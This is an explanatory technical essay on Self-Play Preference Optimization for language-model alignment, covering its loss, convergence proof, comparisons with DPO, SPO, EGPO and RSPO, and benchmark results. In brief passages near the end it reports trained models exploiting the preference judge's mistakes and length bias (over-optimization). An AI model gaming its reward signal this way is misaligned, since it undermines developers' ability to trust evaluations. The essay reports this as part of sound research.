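The win rate is an average over all the responses π_t might give, so SPPO estimates it from a sample. It draws K responses to each prompt, uses a preference model to compare each pair, and takes each response's average probability of winning as the estimate. For K = 5, there are ten pairs.

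The loss uses these probabilities as numerical targets, so errors in the judge's confidence carry over into training. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that the policy can degenerate when the judge is overconfident that one response beats another with nearly the same meaning. To address this, the method adjusts the training targets for such pairs and pushes apart the model's internal representations of the responses. The paper also proves that the game remains constant-sum after the change.

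### Replacing log Z with a constant

One could estimate log Z from B further responses, at the cost of about K × B more comparisons per prompt. Wu and colleagues replace it with η/2, and the loss becomes

E[(log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t|x) − 1/2))²]

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. A response that wins half its comparisons should now keep its probability. One that wins more often should gain, and one that wins less often should lose.

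Wu, Sun and colleagues justify the constant η/2 with two extreme cases, in both of which K grows without limit. If a fair coin decides which response in each pair always wins, every response's win rate approaches one half and log Z approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Z approaches the integral of exp(ηu) over u from 0 to 1, which is (e^η − 1)/η. For η = 1, log Z is then about 0.54, still close to one half. For η = 1,000, the value in their experiments, it is about 993, so the right constant is nearly η. In the ICLR conference version of *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2025), they explain that they chose η/2 because intransitive preferences partly motivated the method, and they suggest tuning the constant as an alternative.

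More generally, η/2 approximates log Z well when η is small. A policy's average win rate against itself is exactly one half, whatever the preferences are. Since the exponential function is convex, log Z is therefore at least η/2, and by a standard inequality for bounded variables it exceeds η/2 by at most η²/8. In the three-response example with η = 1, log Z is 0.502.

A large η removes this protection. With η = 1,000 and the same starting probabilities, log Z is about 558 instead of 500, close to η times the highest win rate. The exact update would also give C almost all the probability and A less than one part in a trillion.

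### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

The convergence theorem concerns the average policy π̄_T, which picks one of the policies from T rounds at random and responds with it. It measures the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap:

max_π P(π ≻ π̄_T) − min_π P(π ≺ π̄_T)

Here P(π ≺ π̄_T) is the probability that π loses to the average policy π̄_T. Since the probabilities of winning and losing add up to one, the gap equals twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. A gap of 0.1 means that no policy beats the average policy more than 55% of the time.

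Theorem 4.1 in the 2024 version states that the gap shrinks as 1/√T if η is proportional to 1/√T and training solves each regression exactly. The language model must therefore be able to represent every updated policy, and training must find each one. The theorem applies to the loss with true win rates and the true log Z, so it doesn't cover the errors from sampling K responses or from replacing log Z with η/2.

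The proof has four steps:

1. **The regret bound.** Take any fixed policy π and let μ_t be the opponent in round t. One update changes the divergence KL(π ‖ π_t) by at most η · P(π ≺ μ_t) − (1 − e^(−η)) · P(π_t ≺ μ_t). If π_t loses much more often than π, the update brings it closer to π. Adding up all T rounds, and using the fact that the divergence cannot fall below zero, gives

   (1 − e^(−η)) · Σ P(π_t ≺ μ_t) ≤ η · Σ P(π ≺ μ_t) + KL(π ‖ π_1)

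   The learner's total losses therefore cannot greatly exceed those of any fixed policy.

2. **The policy as its own opponent.** The bound holds for any sequence of opponents, including one that depends on what the learner does. The proof sets μ_t = π_t.

3. **The value one half.** Each policy loses to itself half the time, so the sum on the left is T/2. On the right, facing each π_t once has the same average result as facing π̄_T for T rounds, so the sum is T · P(π ≺ π̄_T). Dividing by ηT, and using the fact that (1 − e^(−η))/(2η) is at least 1/2 − η/4, gives

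   P(π ≺ π̄_T) ≥ 1/2 − η/4 − KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT)

4. **The choice of η.** A large η increases the first error term, and a small one increases the second. Let L be the largest value of −log π_1(y|x) over all responses, which also bounds the divergence. Setting η = 2√(L/T) makes the two terms equal, and together they come to √(L/T). No policy can then beat π̄_T with probability above 1/2 + √(L/T), so the duality gap is at most 2√(L/T).

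Wu and colleagues choose η = L/√T instead. Their final constants do not quite match that choice, but the 1/√T rate holds either way.

L measures how unlikely the least likely response is under the starting policy. In the three-response example, L is log 5, or about 1.6, and the bound guarantees that after about 640 rounds no opponent wins more than 55% of the time. For the 500-token responses in the APPO calculation, L is at least 5,200, and the same guarantee requires about two million rounds. The bound is tighter against opponents that resemble the starting policy, because step 3 includes the particular opponent's divergence from that policy.

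### What SPPO inherits and what it adds

Wu and colleagues state that their proof follows Freund and Schapire's theorem with slight modifications. Freund and Schapire had shown in 1996 that with n actions and T rounds, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 log n / T) + (log n)/T. They also showed that the learner's average strategy approximately solves the game if the learner faces the worst possible opponent in every round. SPPO's self-play is simpler to run because it doesn't require finding that opponent.

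The loss is SPPO's main contribution. In the classical algorithm, the learner sees the result of every action and updates a list of weights, whereas SPPO trains a neural network to match the updates those weights would receive. The theorem assumes a perfect match, so it doesn't address how hard that is to achieve. SPPO is less closely connected to the group's earlier theory than APPO is, because SPPO's proof uses no uncertainty widths or sub-optimality gap. The ICLR version does cite the group's work on ranking without strong stochastic transitivity as an earlier method that works directly with preference probabilities.

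Swamy and colleagues reached the same update independently and called their method SPO. They wrote it out for prompts and completions but left tests on language models to future work. Their theorem is more general, since it covers tasks with many steps and any learning algorithm whose average regret goes to zero. In the proof, two players start with the same strategy and use the same algorithm. Because the game is symmetric, their updates are always identical, so one player is enough. Swamy and colleagues also proved that the error falls roughly as 1/T, faster than 1/√T, when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin.

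SPO carries out the update by passing the win rate as a reward to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Swamy and colleagues tested it mainly on simulated control tasks, comparing each attempt with a queue of recent ones. A language model cannot share one queue across prompts, because answers to different prompts are not comparable. In a small test with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO came very close to the equilibrium, while a method that learned a reward model usually settled on a single option. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward-model method on some tasks, because it had no learned model to average out the noise. SPPO replaces the reinforcement learning step with a regression, which is easier to run on a large language model.

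### The loss as a policy gradient

Wu and colleagues also give an interpretation of the loss that doesn't depend on the game. Consider the RLHF objective with reward r, reference policy π_ref and β = 1/η, and define

g = r(x, y) − (1/η) · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − b(x)

The gradient of the objective is the average of g · ∇log π_θ(y|x), which equals −η/2 times the average gradient of g². The baseline b(x) depends only on the prompt. Subtracting it reduces the noise in the estimated gradient without changing the average, because ∇log π_θ averages to zero over responses drawn from π_θ. If r is the win rate against π_t, π_ref is π_t and b is 1/2, then g² is SPPO's loss divided by η². The best baseline is (1/η) · log Z, so on this reading the constant 1/2 only has to approximate it reasonably well.

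That argument holds fully only at the start of each round. SPPO draws its responses from π_t and keeps using them while the policy changes. Gu's earlier variance-reduced policy gradient methods also reused old samples, but they reweighted them, which SPPO's loss does not do. Once π_θ differs from π_t, changing the baseline also changes the average gradient. Since η/2 is never larger than log Z, the error from using η/2 in its place pushes the new policy to keep the old policy's responses likely, which holds the new policy closer to the old one.

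The loss can also, in principle, teach the model which tokens in a response helped, even though it is computed on complete responses. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Wu and colleagues show that, for the optimal policy, each token's log-ratio is η times the change in expected value the token causes. This value is a "soft" average that gives more weight to continuations with high win rates. The changes in value add up to the target for the whole response.

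### How the loss differs from DPO's

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) needs no value for log Z, because log Z cancels when DPO takes the difference between two implied rewards. Let a be β · log(π_θ/π_ref) for the winner and b the same quantity for the loser. DPO's loss is −log σ(a − b). If the winner is certain to be preferred, SPPO's loss for the pair, in the same units, is (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

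Suppose training reaches a = −1 and b = −2, so both responses have become less likely. DPO's loss is 0.31, the same as for a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, where the winner has become more likely. SPPO's loss is 4.5 in the first case and zero in the second. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Pal and colleagues that DPO can lower the loser's probability while hardly changing the winner's. They acknowledge that DPO reaches its target policy when preference pairs are plentiful, so the advantage they claim applies when each prompt has only a few pairs.

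DPO can also miss the equilibrium when data are unlimited, because it assumes that each response has a score. In the three-response example, if the data contain every pair equally often, DPO gives all three responses the same implied reward, so its best policy is the reference policy. If that policy gave the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, DPO would leave them unchanged, although C beats that policy 56% of the time. Swamy and colleagues prove that such cases exist for both DPO and RLHF with a reward model. They add that repeating either method with fresh comparisons from the current policy may reach the equilibrium on average.

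REBEL, which Gao and colleagues developed at about the same time, keeps the game formulation but fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their win rates. This cancels log Z, so REBEL needs no constant in its place. But like DPO, it does not prevent the winning response's probability from falling.

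## How far SPPO's guarantee reaches in practice

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO in 2024 on two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They split about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback into three rounds of 20,000. In each round, the current model generated five responses to every prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimated how often each response would beat the others. They then trained the model with SPPO on the best and worst of the five, with η = 1,000. No humans labelled responses during training, so PairRM's judgements defined the game in this experiment.

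The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to rate long answers higher, so the table gives win rates adjusted for length. DPO and IPO also ran for three rounds. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) resembles DPO but uses preference probabilities instead of Bradley-Terry scores.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Characters per answer after round 3 |
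|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% | 2,066 |

Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. On MT-Bench, Mistral fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59, while with DPO it ended at 7.09. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, Mistral rose from 12.6 to 23.3. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 65.74 to 66.75 after two rounds, then fell to 66.40. With DPO it ended at 64.52, because its score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, dropped from 41.93 to 32.30. Llama's leaderboard average rose from 68.37 to 70.29, with more than half of the gain coming from TruthfulQA.

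SPPO did better than two rival methods in the same setting. The convergence theorem may help explain this, depending on how closely the training run matched its conditions.

### Three rounds and a step size of 1,000

The proof limits how often a rival policy can beat SPPO's average policy. If the rival is at KL distance K from the starting policy, and η is set to the best value for that rival, the limit after T rounds is 1/2 + √(K/T). A distance of 2 is modest, since drawing 16 responses from the starting model and keeping the best one gives a distance of about 1.8. For K = 2 and the experiment's three rounds, the limit is 1.32, which is no constraint because a win rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.55 would take 800 rounds, and each prompt in the experiment appeared in only one.

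The best η for K = 2 and T = 3 is about 1.6. At η = 1,000, even after infinitely many rounds of training, the proof guarantees only that no rival wins more than 99.95% of the time.

Such a large η also sets targets that the model cannot reach. With five responses, each counted as tying with itself, the highest possible win rate is 0.9. For a response with that win rate, SPPO's loss sets a target increase in log-probability of 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 400. But a log-probability cannot go above zero. If the model gives each token of a 500-token response a probability of 80%, the response's log-probability starts at about −112 and can rise by at most about 112.

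In practice, therefore, the model moves only a small part of the way to its target. If training raises a response's log-probability by 10, the remaining error falls only from 400 to 390, and the gradient hardly changes. The loss keeps pushing each response's probability up or down in proportion to how far its win rate is from one half. The KL penalty towards the previous policy has a weight of only 1/η = 0.001, so it has little effect. How far the model moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of training steps. The policy-gradient interpretation of the loss therefore describes this run better than the game-theoretic one.

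An ablation supports this view. Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the best and worst responses, which lowers the highest possible win rate to 0.75 and the largest target from 400 to 250. If the model were reaching its targets, this change would alter some probabilities by a factor of e¹⁵⁰. The final AlpacaEval score was 28.26%, compared with 28.53% without the change. Wu and colleagues read this as robustness to noise in the estimated win rates, but one would also expect it if the exact size of the target made little difference.

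### Exact regression

SPPO's theorem assumes that each round's regression is solved exactly. Proving that gradient descent can do this would require nonconvex optimization or deep learning theory, and SPPO's proof uses neither. The limitations Wu and colleagues list include the need for a model expressive enough to represent the update and for sampled responses that cover the possible ones well. They add that replacing log Z with a constant reduces variance only when the constant is close to the true value, and that they trained on one dataset and tested on a few benchmarks.

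Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study what can be proved about a policy that depends on trainable parameters. They analyse a self-play policy gradient similar to what SPPO does at a large η, but with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. The objective is nonconvex in the parameters, so they cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium without further assumptions. The most important is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the gradient to be large whenever an opponent could exploit the policy by a wide margin. This rules out poor stationary points where training might otherwise stop.

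Under these assumptions, they prove that the last policy converges with high probability if the penalty is strong enough. Adding a second penalty for moving away from an earlier policy removes the need for the first to be strong. The assumptions hold for a policy that has a separate parameter for every response and ignores the prompt. They also hold for a broader class of policies that meet certain technical conditions, but it is unclear whether a large language model meets those conditions.

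### The average policy and the last policy

Even with exact updates, the theorem covers only the average policy, whereas Wu and colleagues report results for the last policy. To use the average, a developer would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt, which is feasible for three rounds but hardly for 800.

In the three-response example, the policies circle the equilibrium while drifting outwards, and only their average approaches it. The KL distance from the equilibrium (one third each) to the starting policy (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) is 0.0702, and it rises to 0.0720 after one update with η = 1. Later updates cannot reduce it. The equilibrium policy here wins half the time against any opponent, so each update changes the distance by log Z − η/2, which is never negative and is positive whenever the three win rates differ. Reducing η to 0.1 makes the first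 increase about a hundred times smaller but does not reverse it.

### The game that PairRM defines

Wu and colleagues also had PairRM compare the trained models with one another, which directly tests how close SPPO came to equilibrium. IPO's final model beat SPPO's 55.2% of the time, so SPPO's duality gap was at least 2 × 0.552 − 1, or about 0.10. The true gap may be much larger, since PairRM compared SPPO with only a handful of other models.

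The average policy did worse. After three rounds, it is an equal mixture of the starting model and the models from rounds 1 and 2. IPO's final model beat these three 80.9%, 71.9% and 63.1% of the time, respectively. It therefore beats the mixture 72% of the time, which puts the mixture's gap at 0.44 or more. In a run this short, the model is still improving, so averaging mostly adds weaker versions of it.

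Wu and colleagues reply that PairRM favours long answers and that IPO exploited this bias. IPO's answers were about a quarter longer than SPPO's, and SPPO scored much higher on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length. This is a good reason to prefer SPPO's model, but it doesn't show that the guarantee held in practice. The theorem is about the equilibrium under the judge's preferences, whatever they are, so a policy that wins under PairRM by writing long answers still counts as an opponent. If the judge is biased, training that came closer to equilibrium could produce a worse model.

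### Guarantees for the last policy

Two later algorithms have guarantees for the last policy. The table gives the number of rounds each algorithm needs to reduce the duality gap to ε. It omits all factors that depend on the game, as well as logarithmic factors for SPPO and EGPO.

| Algorithm | Rounds | Policy covered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/ε² | Average | Exact regression in every round |
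| EGPO | 1/ε | Last | Exact win rates and a small step size |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/ε), after an initial phase | Last | An equilibrium that uses every response |

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses extragradient steps, which Gu and his SPPO co-author Huizhuo Yuan had studied in 2023, but its update comes from a 2021 algorithm by Cen and colleagues. After a trial step, EGPO updates the policy using every response's win rate against the policy that the trial step reached. In the three-response example with η = 1, this reduces the distance from equilibrium from 0.0702 to 0.0685, whereas SPPO's step increased it.

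EGPO also pulls the policy towards a fixed reference with a KL penalty of weight β. In the game with this penalty, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ each round, where η is the step size, and random noise in the win rates adds only a constant error. A small enough β also brings the policy close to the equilibrium of the original game. However, η can be at most about 1/(2n) for n possible responses. With three responses and a target gap of 0.1, the distance halves about every 210 rounds. A language model has so many possible responses that the permitted step size is practically zero.

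Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. EGPO's best version beat the reference model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the best rival, according to the same preference model that supplied the training signal. They left SPPO out of the experiment because it is not designed for the game with a penalty, so their comparison with SPPO is only theoretical.

In December 2025, Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They analysed optimistic multiplicative weights, an existing algorithm that uses the previous round's win rates as a forecast for its trial step. It therefore needs only one new set of win rates per round, while EGPO needs two. After an initial phase, the distance to equilibrium falls by a constant factor per round.

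The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. In such a game, every response wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. The cycle of A, B and C meets this requirement, but adding a single gibberish response that loses to all the others violates it, and a language model can produce many such responses. The initial phase can also be long. For ten responses that are equally likely at equilibrium, the earlier bound on its length contained a factor of 10⁴⁰. The corresponding factor in Chen and colleagues' bound is 10⁸, and they believe the bound could be tightened further.

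Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with SPPO in simulated games with 10 or 100 responses. SPPO failed to converge even after an extensive search over its settings. They suspect that the ten gradient steps they allowed for each regression were too few. But SPPO and similar methods already took three to ten times as long as the alternatives, and more steps would have made SPPO even slower. The result shows how much can depend on the assumption that each regression is solved exactly. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to test their own algorithm on a language model.

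### RSPO adds a fixed reference

Gu and Yuan later co-wrote *RSPO* (Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization; Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at ICML in 2026. The team first ran SPPO on Mistral for nine rounds instead of three. The AlpacaEval score peaked at 29.17% in round 3, and the later rounds made the model worse. They suspect over-optimization, in which the model learns to exploit PairRM's mistakes.

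Wu and colleagues had seen no over-optimization after three rounds. Their evidence was that letting PairRM choose the best of 16 answers per prompt still raised Mistral's score from 28.53% to 32.13%. The two findings are compatible, since PairRM may still be useful at round 3 but misleading later.

SPPO's reference model changes each round, so small shifts away from the starting model can add up. RSPO adds a penalty to SPPO's loss for distance from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tried several penalties. Reverse KL, the kind used in RLHF, mainly penalizes the model for giving responses that the starting model would rarely give. With forward KL, the penalty is for rarely giving responses that the starting model often gives. In their tests, reverse KL raised win rates and forward KL shortened the answers. They used both for Mistral and reverse KL alone for the other two models.

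They also prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, with the distance shrinking by a constant factor each round. The proof treats each update as exact and assumes that the responses come from the policy being trained. The penalty must also curve at least as strongly as entropy does, which rules out forward KL on its own but allows the combination. η must not exceed the penalty's weight. The weights for Mistral were 0.1 and 0.5, so if RSPO kept SPPO's η of 1,000, it was far outside the range the theorem covers.

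The measured gains were substantial for two of the three models:

| Base model | SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.53% | 35.44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.77% | 43.66% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.54% | 51.83% |

These are again AlpacaEval win rates adjusted for length. On Mistral, RSPO was behind SPPO after the first round (23.16% against 24.79%) and gained most of its eventual lead in the third. RSPO also gave more varied wording across its answers to the same prompt than SPPO did. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of RSPO's penalty for each base model but ran their own SPPO baseline with its default settings, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

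RSPO's penalty may partly make up for a weak preference model. On Llama, SPPO trained with an eight-billion-parameter preference model did only about as well as RSPO trained with the smaller PairRM. Training RSPO with the larger preference model improved its score by just 0.44 points.
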